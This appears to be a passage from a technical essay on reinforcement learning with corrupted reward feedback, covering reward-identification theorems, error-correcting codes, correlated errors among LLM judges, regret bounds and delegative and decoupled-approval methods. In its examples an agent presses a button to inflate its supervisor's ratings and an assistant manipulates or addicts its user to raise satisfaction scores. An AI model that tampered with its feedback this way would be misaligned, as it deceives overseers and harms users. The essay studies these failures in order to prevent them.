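Take two candidate reward functions, $R_1$ and $R_2$, in an environment with given transition probabilities and a given observation graph. Let $O(R_1,R_2)$ be the set of states from which the agent can see at least one state where the two candidates differ. Assume that the class allows every pattern of corruption within the limit. Then $R_1$ and $R_2$ can produce identical readings if and only if

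$$O(R_1,R_2) \text{ contains no safe state} \quad\text{and}\quad |O(R_1,R_2)| \le 2q.$$

To prove the first direction, suppose the readings are the same whether $R_1$ or $R_2$ is true. Every state in $O(R_1,R_2)$ gives a reading for some state where the candidates differ, and that reading can't match both. So every state in the set is corrupt under at least one of the two explanations, which means none of them can be safe. Each explanation allows at most $q$ corrupt states, so the set has at most $2q$ members.

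For the other direction, suppose the set is divided into two groups of at most $q$ states each, where every reading from the first group matches $R_1$ and every reading from the second matches $R_2$. The remaining states provide readings only of rewards on which the candidates agree, so those readings can be accurate under both. The corrupt states are then the second group if $R_1$ is the true reward and the first group if $R_2$ is. In either case at most $q$ states are corrupt, and the readings are the same.

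When the class contains every reward function, two candidates may differ in just one state $s'$. Then $O(R_1,R_2)$ is $O(s')$, so the agent can be sure of telling them apart only if $s'$ has a safe observer or more than $2q$ observers. The theorem's condition is therefore necessary as well as sufficient for unrestricted rewards. It remains necessary under the "easy environment" assumption from the previous section. With $N$ risky states, one of them can have reward $1/N$ or 1 while all the others have reward 1, and both reward functions satisfy that assumption.

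If the agent knows how rewards in different states are related, it may need fewer observers. Suppose there are three states, each visible only from itself, with $q = 1$, and the agent knows that the true rewards are either $(0,0,0)$ or $(1,1,1)$. Each state has only one observer, so the theorem doesn't apply. But the two candidates differ in all three states, which together have three observers, more than $2q = 2$. If the readings are 1, 1 and 0, the true rewards must be $(1,1,1)$. Everitt and colleagues correctly note that ordinary reinforcement learning can satisfy the conditions of their theorem only when there is no corruption, but the agent can recover the rewards here even though this is an ordinary CRMDP with no decoupled feedback.

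In an intermediate case, at least three rooms form a ring, and one of them has a charging dock. The room with the dock is worth 1 and the others 0. The robot can see each room's reward from that room and from the next one clockwise, so every room has two observers. With $q = 1$ and unrestricted rewards, each room would need three observers. But any two hypotheses about the dock's location assign different rewards to exactly two rooms, and those rooms have at least three observers between them, so the robot can always find the dock. Assuming that rewards change smoothly from state to state restricts the candidates in a similar way.

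Everitt and colleagues remark after their theorem that a similar result holds under slightly weaker conditions if the agent works out which states are corrupt and then ignores them. Suppose that $q = 1$, that $s_1$ has observers $A$, $B$ and $C$, and that $s_2$ has only $A$ and $B$. If the vote on $s_1$ shows that $A$ is corrupt, the agent can rely on $B$ for $s_2$. However, $A$ may be accurate about $s_1$ and wrong only about $s_2$. The agent then can't detect the corruption from the vote on $s_1$, and the two readings for $s_2$ are tied. So with unrestricted rewards and corruption, this method can't weaken the exact condition for a guarantee, although it will often help in practice. It does give a guarantee if a corrupt state is wrong about every state it observes. That is a strong assumption, since even a sensor stuck at 1 is right about states that are worth 1.

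### Two observers that agree, and two that don't

The earlier two-state example of decoupled feedback from Everitt and colleagues does not meet the theorem's condition. At most one state is corrupt, so the theorem requires at least three observers per state, but each state has only two. The agent still learns the true rewards because the two sets of readings happen to agree.

| Readings in $s_1$ | Readings in $s_2$ | Possible true rewards |
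|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) or (1, 0) |

In the first row, two observers support each value and only one can be corrupt, so the stopping rule applies. In the second row, the observers disagree about $s_1$, and the agent can't tell which is right. They agree that $s_2$ is worth 1, so the agent can go there and lose nothing. In the third row, the agent knows that one state is worth 1 and the other 0, but not which is which. If it divides its time equally between them, it loses 0.5 a step on average.

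The true rewards could be $(0,1)$ in all three rows. Whether the agent can identify them depends on the particular corruption as well as on the rewards and the observation graph. If the theorem's condition holds, the agent can identify the true rewards under every pattern of corruption within the limit. With two observers, the agent is guaranteed only to notice a wrong reading.

### Error-correcting codes

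Coding theory also distinguishes detecting an error from correcting it. A code represents each message by a string of symbols called a codeword. The *Hamming distance* between two strings of equal length is the number of positions at which they differ. If every pair of codewords is at least $d$ apart, the receiver can detect up to $d-1$ wrong symbols, because so few changes can't turn one codeword into another. The receiver can correct the errors only if the damaged string is still closer to the original codeword than to any other, which holds for up to $(d-1)/2$ wrong symbols, rounded down.

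In a decoupled CRMDP, the message is the reward function, and its codeword is the full set of readings that the agent would get without corruption. All the readings from one state form one symbol, so a corrupt state damages only one symbol, however many of its readings are wrong. The distance between the codewords for $R_1$ and $R_2$ is the size of $O(R_1,R_2)$. Correcting $q$ corrupt states requires a distance of at least $2q+1$, which is the exact condition again. A safe state is a symbol that can't be damaged, so two codewords that differ there are always distinguishable.

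| Setting | Smallest distance | Corrupt states the agent can detect | Corrupt states it can correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each reward visible only from its own state | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two states, both visible from both | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Three self-observing states, all 0 or all 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| The shower's reward, visible from four rooms | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The third row is the simplest textbook code, which sends each bit three times. An engineer can choose a code with as much distance as the channel requires, but the environment largely determines the observation graph. A designer can still add arrows to the graph, for instance by having people in more rooms answer the robot's questions.

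### Sensors under attack

Control engineers have an equivalent result for a different problem. In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) consider a machine whose condition is a list of numbers $x$ that changes by a known linear rule, $x(t+1) = Ax(t)$. The machine has $p$ sensors, whose correct readings are $Cx(t)$, but an attacker controls up to $q$ of them and can make those read anything. The task is to recover the initial condition $x(0)$ from $T$ rounds of readings.

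Two initial conditions that differ by $z$ produce different correct readings at exactly those sensors where $z$ would leave a trace. Fawzi and colleagues prove that recovery is always possible if and only if, for every nonzero $z$,

$$|\mathrm{supp}(Cz) \cup \mathrm{supp}(CAz) \cup \dots \cup \mathrm{supp}(CA^{T-1}z)| > 2q,$$

where $\mathrm{supp}$ lists the sensors with a nonzero reading. In other words, more than $2q$ sensors must be able to tell any two initial conditions apart. Their proof of necessity also divides the distinguishing sensors into two groups of at most $q$ and lets either group be the corrupt one.

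Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, call a system *$s$-sparse observable* if the remaining sensors still determine its state after any $s$ of them are removed. They show that the state can be recovered despite attacks on up to $s$ sensors if and only if the system is $2s$-sparse observable. (*On Redundant Observability* (2018) gives an equivalent condition in terms of error-correcting matrices.) For unrestricted rewards and no safe states, the identification theorem's condition has the same form: after any $2q$ observers are removed, the agent must still be able to see every state's reward from at least one remaining observer.

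*Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) makes the connection with codes explicit. It shows that a system which can lose at most $\theta$ arbitrary sensors has a smallest Hamming distance of $\theta+1$, so it can detect attacks on $\theta$ sensors and correct attacks on $k$ sensors whenever $2k \le \theta$. (At one point the paper prints this as $2k < \theta$, which doesn't match its own condition.) In its example of a tie, the system has five sensors, $\theta$ is 3 and the attacker controls two sensors. The same readings could come from one initial condition with sensors 4 and 5 under attack, or from another with sensors 2 and 3 under attack.

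One difference between the two problems is that repeated readings of a moving machine provide new information. Two readings from a position sensor also give the speed, so three position sensors are enough to recover both quantities when one sensor is under attack. In a CRMDP, by contrast, the true rewards don't change, so a second visit to the same observer adds nothing once the agent has seen all its readings. Fawzi and colleagues also find that almost every linear system can tolerate attacks on any number of sensors below half, the maximum possible. An observation graph tolerates that much corruption only if nearly every state's reward is visible from nearly every other state.

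In the control papers, the set of attacked sensors must stay the same, but the attacker can change their false readings arbitrarily from step to step. Everitt and colleagues assume that a corrupt state gives the same false readings on every visit, but the identification theorem's proof also works when those readings vary, because the vote requires only a limit on how many observers ever give false ones. If the fault moves around the house, $q$ must count every room where the robot gets a wrong reading, even if only one room is faulty at a time.

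Noise makes cross-checking harder but still possible. In another example from Mishra and colleagues, one of three sensors may be under attack. Without noise, the two good sensors agree exactly, so a majority vote gives the right answer. Noise removes that exact agreement, so the algorithm instead searches for a pair whose readings are statistically consistent over a long period. An agent with noisy reward readings could likewise average many readings from each observer before taking the vote.

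### How many corrupt states?

The agent can't learn $q$ from its readings. Disagreement between them shows that some states are corrupt, so it can rule out a value of $q$ that is too low. But even when the readings agree, every observer could be corrupt in the same way. The limit $q$ has to come from another source, such as tests of the robot's sensor in a sample of rooms.

If the limit $q$ is too low, the vote can give a wrong value without any sign of error. Suppose five rooms give readings for the shower and the robot assumes that at most two are corrupt. If three are corrupt and all three read 1, the robot will conclude that the shower is worth 1 and treat this as proven. The size of the majority shows how much the conclusion depends on $q$. A value with $k$ votes is certain as long as fewer than $k$ observers are corrupt, so a unanimous vote among five holds with up to four corrupt rooms,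 while a three-to-two vote holds with at most two.

But the agent doesn't need to know $q$ to find the best answer. Fawzi and colleagues describe a method that looks for the smallest set of attacked sensors that could explain the data, and prove that it succeeds whenever any method can guarantee success. For rewards, the equivalent rule is to choose the reward function that requires the fewest corrupt states. If the exact condition holds for the actual number of corrupt states, this rule finds the true reward, because a rival that required as few corrupt states would violate the condition. The agent therefore needs $q$ only to know whether to trust the result. In the sensor problem, the search is computationally hard in general, and they also offer a faster method that works under a stricter condition. For unrestricted rewards that satisfy the theorem's condition, a separate vote on each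 state is enough.

Limiting only the total number of corrupt states in the environment can also require far more observers than necessary. If 1 percent of 10,000 states are corrupt, $q$ is 100 and every state needs 201 observers. The proof depends only on how many of the observers of any one state are corrupt, so a designer who can limit that number directly needs fewer. If corruption struck 1 percent of states at random, independently of one another, five observers would be enough. The chance that three or more of the five are corrupt is about one in 100,000, so on average the agent would misjudge at most 0.1 of the 10,000 rewards. Unlike the theorem, this calculation assumes independence.

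### Where the error comes from

The theorem assumes that corruption depends on the state where the agent receives a reading, whatever state the reading is about. Everitt and colleagues consider this natural for sensory faults, since a short circuit in the shower affects whatever the robot perceives there. They also allow for an agent that finds a place where all the stories it hears are about its own greatness. That place is only one corrupt state, so the agent can overrule it with a majority of stories heard elsewhere.

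Everitt and colleagues accept that the assumption suits other errors less well, such as a supervisor's misjudgement. If the supervisor wrongly believes that showering is worth 1 and repeats this in all 20 rooms, all 20 rooms are corrupt and $q$ must be at least 20. A misleading book is also misleading in every room where the robot reads it. They conclude that stories and careful evaluations can solve the problem of sensory corruption under reasonably realistic assumptions. This is plausible for errors that depend on the robot's location, but their argument gives no reason to think that the stories or evaluations are themselves correct. They suggest that agents with several kinds of evidence are likely to be the safest, as humans learn from pleasure and pain, other people's behaviour, stories and their parents.

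The agent must also know which state it is in. If the robot mistakes the shower for a different room on each of three visits, it counts one faulty sensor as three separate sources. Mistaking which state a reading is *about* is less harmful if it happens only in corrupt states, because it adds wrong readings only to states that already count as corrupt.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) studies a related problem, in which human evaluators see only part of the state. It examines whether a learning system can infer the true reward given what the evaluators see and how they form their beliefs. In one example, actions $a$ and $c$ look the same to the evaluator, while $b$ looks different. Some reward function that fits the feedback then ranks $a$ highest, even if $a$ is the worst of the three, because the feedback reveals only an average over $a$ and $c$. If the evaluator thinks $a$ and $c$ are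 equally likely, respective rewards of 0 and 1 have the same average as rewards of 10 and −9. More evaluators with the same view would give the same average, so a vote among them can't resolve the ambiguity.

### Observers that share an error

The theorem holds even if the wrong readings are perfectly correlated, as long as there are at most $q$ of them. In practice, though, a common cause can easily make more observers wrong than any limit that seemed reasonable when each was considered separately. For example, if the robot's own sensor is broken, its readings are corrupt in every room.

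Panels of language models that judge other models' outputs show how this can happen. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to label 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer was the majority label among 100 human annotators. A panel of nine can outvote up to four corrupt judges, but this panel's majority was right on only 72 percent of the pairs, so at least five judges were wrong on the other 28 percent. Kohli estimates that the panel would have been right about 94 percent of the time if the judges had made errors independently at the same individual rates.

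Even unanimity was no proof. All nine judges gave the same label on 319 pairs, and on 29 of these the label was wrong. Kohli summarises the correlation with a standard formula for the effective number of independent votes among $k$ judges,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}},$$

where $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this is about 2.2, and it could never exceed 2.6 however many similar judges joined the panel. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

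Kohli drew the pairs equally from those with low, medium and high disagreement among the annotators, so some of the judges' "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also finds correlated errors when judges choose the better of two responses, and judges from different providers are about as correlated as judges from the same one. It cautions that the effective number of votes measures lost information and doesn't predict how often a majority will be right.

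*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that averaging reduces errors peculiar to individual judges but can't expose an error they all share. Comparing feedback from different states fails for the same reason when every state is corrupt in the same way. Only a reading from outside the panel, such as one from a safe state, can reveal the shared error.

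## From knowing the reward to low regret

Once enough observers have revealed the true reward of every room, the robot knows what to aim for, but it may still not know how its actions move it around the house. It loses reward while it learns both. Everitt and colleagues prove that these losses can stay sublinear. Under the conditions of the identification theorem, the CR agent, which maximises expected true reward given its prior, satisfies

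$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\tfrac{1}{T}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal{M},\pi^{\mathrm{CR}},T) = 0.$$

When each state's reward was visible only from that state, the same agent had almost the worst possible regret.

### Two phases and their costs

The proof begins with a simpler agent, which explores at random until it has the readings it needs to work out $R$. It then runs UCRL2, the standard algorithm for ordinary MDPs, using $R$ in place of the reward readings.

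UCRL2, the algorithm in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010), keeps a set of all the MDPs that are statistically plausible given its experience so far. It picks the one in which it could earn the most reward and follows a nearly optimal policy for it. When the number of times it has taken some action in some state has doubled, it recomputes the set and picks again. The algorithm does well unless its optimistic choice is wrong, in which case it collects the data that will correct that choice.

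A wrong choice may also leave the agent in a bad part of the environment. The cost of getting back depends on the *diameter* $D$, the average travel time between the two states that are farthest apart, when the agent takes the quickest route. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, UCRL2's regret after $T$ steps is at most

$$34\,D|S|\sqrt{|A|\,T\log(T/\delta)}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where the user chooses $\delta$.

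Everitt and colleagues set $\delta = 1/\sqrt{T}$. If UCRL2 fails, it loses at most $T$, so the possibility of failure adds at most $\sqrt{T}$ to the expected regret. Every step of the random walk costs at most 1. If the walk lasts $N_{\text{exp}}$ steps on average, the two-phase agent's regret is at most

$$N_{\text{exp}} + cD|S|\sqrt{|A|\,T\log T} + \sqrt{T}, \qquad c = 34\sqrt{3/2} \approx 42.$$

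The first term doesn't depend on $T$ and the other two grow more slowly than $T$, so the average loss per step tends to zero.

### How long the exploration takes

To bound $N_{\text{exp}}$, take any state $s$. Wherever the agent is, some policy reaches $s$ in at most $D$ steps on average, so it reaches $s$ within $2D$ steps at least half the time. A random walk picks the same $2D$ actions as that policy with probability $|A|^{-2D}$. Each block of $2D$ steps therefore reaches $s$ with probability at least $\tfrac12|A|^{-2D}$, so the average time to reach $s$ is at most $4D|A|^{2D}$.

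Each visit to $s$ gives a reading for one randomly chosen state, so any particular reading takes $|S|$ visits on average. There are $|S|^2$ pairs of a place to observe from and a state to observe. Adding up the times for all of them as if the agent had to search for each one separately gives

$$N_{\text{exp}} \le 4D|A|^{2D}|S|^3.$$

For a diameter of 5, 4 actions and 25 states, this is about $3.3\times10^{11}$ steps, or ten years at a thousand steps per second.

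An agent that knows the transition probabilities and can stay where it is needs far fewer steps. It visits each of the 25 states and stays there until it has seen a reading for every state. Travelling takes about 125 steps in total, and collecting the 25 equally likely readings takes about 95 steps on average at each state, so the whole tour takes about 2,500 steps. This agent doesn't need UCRL2 either, because it can compute the best policy as soon as it knows $R$. After the tour, its regret grows only while it travels to where that policy earns its reward.

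Most of the gap between these figures arises because the bound has to hold for the worst environment of a given size. On a 5-by-5 grid whose edges wrap around, the diameter is 4 and the bound is 16 billion steps, but a random walk would collect all 625 readings in roughly 4,500 steps. The usual measure of such times is *covering length*, which *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* (2018) defines as the number of steps needed to try every action in every state with probability at least one half. The paper also looks for conditions under which random exploration is good enough.

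In some environments, however, a random walk explores too slowly. Suppose a corridor has five doors in a row, and at each door one of four actions leads onward while the other three lead back to the start. A random walk takes 1,364 steps on average to reach the end, and with ten doors it takes about 1.4 million. An agent that remembers which actions worked can learn the way through either corridor in a few hundred steps at most. *A Provably Efficient Sample Collection Strategy for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) studies this kind of directed exploration when the transition probabilities are unknown. Its agent is given a required number of visits for every state and action and tries to complete them as quickly as possible, which is close to what the first phase needs.

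Even with better exploration, the regret from UCRL2 would remain. In the example with 25 states, the bound on that regret exceeds $T$, and so guarantees nothing, until about 2.3 billion steps. The bound is this large partly because the analysis is loose. Jaksch and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below $0.015\sqrt{D|S||A|T}$ in every sufficiently large MDP, so growth with $\sqrt{T}$ is unavoidable in general. Their upper bound is larger than this by a factor of about $\sqrt{D|S|}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2020) reduces that factor to $\sqrt{\Gamma}$ for a variant of UCRL2, where $\Gamma$ is the number of states that can follow a given state and action. The improvement is large in a house where each action can lead to only two or three rooms.

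### From the two-phase agent to the Bayesian one

The theorem is about the CR agent, which doesn't follow the two-phase plan. The last step of the proof compares the two. Let $b(\mu)$ be the prior probability of environment $\mu$, and let $B(T)$ be the bound on the two-phase agent's regret, which holds in every environment in the class. The CR agent maximises expected true reward under $b$, so no agent has lower expected regret under $b$, and

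$$\sum_{\mu} b(\mu)\,\mathrm{Reg}(\mu,\pi^{\mathrm{CR}},T) \le B(T).$$

Regret is never negative, so each term of the sum is at most $B(T)$. Dividing by the prior probability gives

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mu,\pi^{\mathrm{CR}},T) \le \frac{B(T)}{b(\mu)}.$$

For a fixed environment this bound is sublinear, but it divides by $b(\mu)$, so it is weak if the designer thought that environment unlikely. Regret in such an environment can in fact be large. Suppose a robot is in a room worth 0.5 per step and sees an unopened door. With probability one in a million, the door leads to a room worth 1 per step, where the robot can stay. Otherwise it leads to a cellar, and the robot loses one unit of reward on the detour. Opening the door increases expected reward only if the robot has more than about two million steps left. Over a million steps, the CR agent never opens it, and loses 500,000 units of reward if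 the better room is there.

In a finite class, dividing $B(T)$ by the lowest prior probability of any environment gives a sublinear bound on the worst-case regret. Everitt and colleagues state the theorem for countable classes, which can be infinite only through the transition probabilities, since there are finitely many states, actions and possible rewards. In an infinite class, the prior probabilities have no positive minimum, so this division gives no bound. The proof assumes that if the worst-case regret were linear, some single environment would have linear regret, but the worst environment could be different for each $T$. For infinite classes, the proof therefore establishes sublinear regret in each environment, at a rate that depends on the environment, but not sublinear worst-case regret over the class.

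### Learning the reward too late, or never

Theorem 20 also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. Without that assumption, an agent can learn $R$ perfectly and still have linear regret. Suppose the agent must choose between two doors before it has any information, and either door locks permanently behind it. One leads to a garden worth 1 per step and the other to a cellar worth 0. In either place, it receives accurate readings of both rewards, so it soon knows the whole reward function. If it picked the cellar, it still loses 1 on every remaining step.

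Knowing $R$ in advance wouldn't help if the agent can't tell which action leads to which state. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two environments. In one, action $a$ keeps the agent in a state with reward 1, while action $b$ sends it to a *trap*, here a state with reward 0 that it can never leave. In the other, the two actions are swapped. If the agent's first action is $a$ with probability $p$, it loses about $(1-p)T$ in the first environment and at least about $pT$ in the second, so its worst-case regret is at least about $T/2$. The No Free Lunch theorem uses a similar pair of environments, but there the agent is uncertain about rewards rather than transitions.

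An agent can have no regret while part of $R$ stays unknown, as with the shower known to be worth at most 0.5. The layout of the house can also make an unknown reward irrelevant. Suppose the robot can stay in a kitchen worth 0.8. It can also go down to a storeroom, but it can stay there for only one step, and the round trip includes three steps on stairs worth 0. Even if the storeroom were worth 1, the trip would average only 0.25 per step, so the robot has no reason to go, and it does not matter if every reading for the storeroom is corrupt. In general, the agent has no regret if it follows a policy that is optimal under every reward function still consistent with its readings. The two-phase agent does not take this into account in its first phase, and spends time on readings that could never change its behaviour.

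### Asking an advisor about traps

Kosoy deals with traps by letting the agent delegate. At any step, the agent can let an advisor choose the action and watch what the advisor does. The advisor must be what Kosoy calls *$\epsilon$-sane*, meaning that it never takes an action that destroys long-term value and that in every state it takes a long-term optimal action with probability greater than $\epsilon$. Such an advisor can still be quite poor. If no action is dangerous, an advisor that picks uniformly at random is $\epsilon$-sane for small enough $\epsilon$, so an agent that always delegated could still have linear regret.

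The agent begins with $N$ hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's behaviour, and discards any that become very improbable. It regularly picks one at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it. But it takes an action itself only if the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. Otherwise it delegates to the advisor.

In the mirrored environments, neither action passes this test at first, so the agent delegates. If $b$ leads to the trap, the advisor takes $a$. The advisor would never take $a$ in the swapped environment, so the agent learns from a single delegation which environment it is in.

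Kosoy uses a discount factor $\gamma$, so the effective number of steps is $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$. The agent's total regret grows at most as $H^{3/4}$, and the number of delegations is of order $H^{1/4}$ with high probability. For $H = 10^8$, $H^{3/4}$ is a million and $H^{1/4}$ is a hundred. The constants in front of these powers grow roughly as $N^{3/2}$, where $N$ is the number of hypotheses, so the bounds would be much weaker for a large set of hypotheses. As with the CR agent, part of this growth comes from turning a bound on average regret over $N$ equally likely hypotheses into a worst-case bound, which multiplies the bound by $N$.

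An earlier post, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017), extends the method to environments with corrupt states, in which neither the reward signal nor the advisor is reliable. Its conditions apply only in uncorrupted states, where the agent must be able to read the true reward, the advisor must never take an action that could lead to a corrupt state, and some nearly optimal action must be certain to avoid corruption. Regret grows at the same rate as before under these conditions. The proof treats all corrupt states as a single trap with reward 0, so avoiding corruption becomes a case of avoiding traps.

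The advisor's actions let the robot distinguish the two houses that give identical readings but differ in whether the shower sensor works, without ever learning the true reward for showering. If the sensor is broken, the advisor never goes to the shower. If it works, the shower is the best room, and the advisor goes there with probability greater than $\epsilon$ each time the robot delegates. In that case, with $\epsilon = 0.1$, the chance that the advisor never visits the shower in 50 delegations is below 0.6 percent.

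The result depends heavily on these conditions, which exclude a house where the best room has a broken sensor, since no nearly optimal policy could then avoid corruption. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2019), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, delegation ensures under certain assumptions that the agent's reward and advice channels are never corrupted. Kosoy's proof supports a slightly weaker claim, because the algorithm can discard the true hypothesis by mistake, with a probability that shrinks as $H$ grows but isn't zero. For infinitely many hypotheses, the post shows that the agent eventually learns to do well, but not how quickly.

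Kosoy calls her requirement on the advisor unrealistic for humans, because the advisor must already be able to avoid every catastrophe. Her follow-up, *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL*, relaxes it by adding *dangerous* states, in which the advisor may lose long-term value at a small rate. In its example, each step carries a small chance of disaster until someone enters the correct $n$-bit code. The advisor types at random and would need about $2^n$ steps to find the code, but it can recognise the code when it sees it. The agent has a short list of candidates, so it types each one and lets the advisor decide whether to confirm. If the per-step chance of disaster falls as $n^{-5}$, then as $n$ grows the advisor alone almost certainly fails, while the agent's overall chance of disaster falls at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$.

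Kosoy's 2017 post recalls an earlier setting, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, in which the agent does not see the reward signal and only the advisor knows the reward function. Regret there grows as the two-thirds power of the horizon, but the optimal action must be the one the advisor is most likely to take, a much stronger assumption than sanity.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows that an agent with a mentor must in general either ask for help constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. The agent can avoid both if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable in the ordinary setting without catastrophes. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) builds on this result to achieve sublinear regret with a sublinear number of questions,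 even with traps and infinitely many states. Its agent sees states and the mentor's answers but no rewards, so there is no reward channel to corrupt. But the paper measures regret against the mentor, not the best policy, whereas Kosoy's agent can greatly outperform its advisor. The agent also has to generalise from familiar states to similar ones, which is slow when states have many dimensions. In $n$ dimensions the regret bound grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, so with $n = 10$ it takes $10^{22}$ times as many steps to reduce the bound on average regret tenfold.

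### When the learned reward is only approximately right

Because accurate readings contain no noise, the majority vote recovers $R$ exactly. With noisy readings, the agent gets an estimate $\tilde{R}$. If this estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of $R$ in *every* state, the policy that is best for $\tilde{R}$ loses at most $2\varepsilon$ per step.

To prove this, write $G(\pi)$ and $\tilde{G}(\pi)$ for the expected totals of $R$ and $\tilde{R}$ that policy $\pi$ collects over $T$ steps. The two totals differ by at most $\varepsilon T$ for any policy. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy for $R$ and $\tilde{\pi}$ the best for $\tilde{R}$. Then

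$$G(\tilde{\pi}) \ge \tilde{G}(\tilde{\pi}) - \varepsilon T \ge \tilde{G}(\pi^*) - \varepsilon T \ge G(\pi^*) - 2\varepsilon T.$$

The factor of 2 is necessary. If one room is worth $0.5+\varepsilon$ and another $0.5-\varepsilon$, and the agent estimates both at 0.5, it may settle in the worse one, which is worth $2\varepsilon$ less.

A fixed $\varepsilon$ still gives linear regret, so the agent must make its estimate more accurate when it has more time. Suppose an agent that knows the transition probabilities averages $n$ readings from each observer and takes the median of those averages. With more than $2q$ observers, of which at most $q$ are corrupt, the median always lies between two accurate observers' averages. Its error is therefore about $1/\sqrt{n}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. If each round of readings takes $K$ steps, the total loss is about

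$$Kn + \frac{2T}{\sqrt{n}},$$

which is smallest at $n = (T/K)^{2/3}$, where it equals $3K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. Regret is again sublinear, though it grows faster than $\sqrt{T}$.

A small *average* error gives no such guarantee. Suppose a house has 100 rooms, where the shower is worth 0 and the other 99 rooms are worth 0.9 each. The robot estimates every room correctly except the shower, which it estimates at 1. The average error is 0.01, yet the robot goes to the shower and loses 0.9 per step. With 10,000 rooms, the average error would be 0.0001 and the loss would be the same. This can happen even when good states are plentiful. In the easy environment with 100 risky states, the two corrupt readings can make an agent lose 0.99 per step, although the average error is only about 0.02.

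The average usually reflects how often each state appears in the data, and the agent then changes how often it visits each state. Let $d(s)$ be the share of the data that comes from state $s$, let $\rho_\pi(s)$ be the share of its time that policy $\pi$ spends there, and let $\kappa_\pi$ be the largest value of $\rho_\pi(s)/d(s)$. If the average error over the data is $\varepsilon$, the average error along the path of $\pi$ is at most $\kappa_\pi\varepsilon$. The argument for the uniform bound then gives a loss per step of at most

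$$(\kappa_{\tilde{\pi}} + \kappa_{\pi^*})\,\varepsilon.$$

In the house with 100 rooms and equal data from each, a policy that stays in one room has $\kappa = 100$. To guarantee a loss below 0.1 per step, the average error would have to be below 0.0005, a twentieth of the robot's average error. If only one reading in a million came from the shower, $\kappa$ for staying there would be a million, and an error far too small to notice in the average could still determine where the robot goes.

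## Corruption that affects every query equally

Most of the guarantees so far rely on accurate readings from a source such as a safe state or a majority of observers. A robot with a single supervisor may have neither, because something it does could distort every rating the supervisor sends. Uesato and colleagues show that the robot can still learn which action is best if the distortion shifts all the ratings by the same amount. In their method, *decoupled approval*, the robot samples the actions it asks about from its policy, independently of the actions it takes, and learns only from the supervisor's answers.

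### The corrupt feedback MDP

In an ordinary MDP, the reward is both the standard by which the designer judges the agent and the signal from which the agent learns. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, separate these two roles. Their *corrupt feedback MDP* has a true reward $r(s,a)$, which serves only for evaluation, and a channel for questions and answers. At step $t$ the agent is in state $S_t$, takes an action $A_t$ and sends a query $K_t$. The correct answer is $\delta(S_t,K_t)$, but the agent receives

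$$\tilde{D}_{t+1} = c\big(S_{t+1},\, K_t,\, \delta(S_t,K_t)\big).$$

The corruption function $c$ depends on $S_{t+1}$, the state after the action, so an action can alter the feedback that arrives with it. The agent's designer chooses what kind of feedback $\delta$ provides, but $c$ is part of the environment.

Kumar and colleagues give the example of an automated assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction. It might get the user addicted to games, because an addicted user is easier to predict and please. The user's state of mind is then part of $S_{t+1}$, and $c$ describes the gap between what the user now reports and what the user wanted before the manipulation.

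In decoupled approval, $\delta(s,k)$ is the supervisor's *approval* of action $k$ in state $s$. It is higher for actions the supervisor prefers, with their long-term effects taken into account. The agent therefore doesn't need to plan ahead, and can simply pick the action with the highest approval at each step. The key restriction is on the corruption, which must have the form

$$c(s',k,d) = d + c_{s'}.$$

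The offset $c_{s'}$ can be any size and can differ from state to state, but it can't depend on the query. Every state may be corrupt, which is allowed under the identification theorem only if there are safe observers. But the corruption must take this form, whereas a corrupt state in a CRMDP can give any false readings.

### A button that adds 10

Uesato and colleagues analyse an example with two actions, which we can picture as a robot either washing the dishes or pressing a button on its supervisor's tablet. The supervisor's approval is 1 for washing and 0 for pressing, but pressing adds 10 to whatever rating arrives on that step.

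| Action taken | Rating if the query is washing | Rating if the query is pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Wash | 1 | 0 |
| Press | 11 | 10 |

A robot that always asks about the action it takes sees only the 1 in the top row and the 10 in the bottom row, so it learns to press the button. It could instead ask first and act only after the rating arrives, when the action can no longer corrupt it, but then it would have to wait for a person at every step. Decoupled approval doesn't require this wait. If the robot presses the button with probability $p$, the average rating is $1+10p$ for washing and $10p$ for pressing, so washing is ahead by 1 for every $p$.

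### Why the offset cancels

Suppose the policy has adjustable parameters $\theta$, and write $\pi_\theta(k\mid s)$ for the probability that it picks $k$ in state $s$. After each rating $\tilde{d}$, a *policy gradient* algorithm changes $\theta$ by a small multiple of

$$\tilde{d}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k\mid s).$$

The gradient in this expression, called the score function, points in the direction that makes $k$ more likely, so high ratings reinforce $k$ more than low ones.

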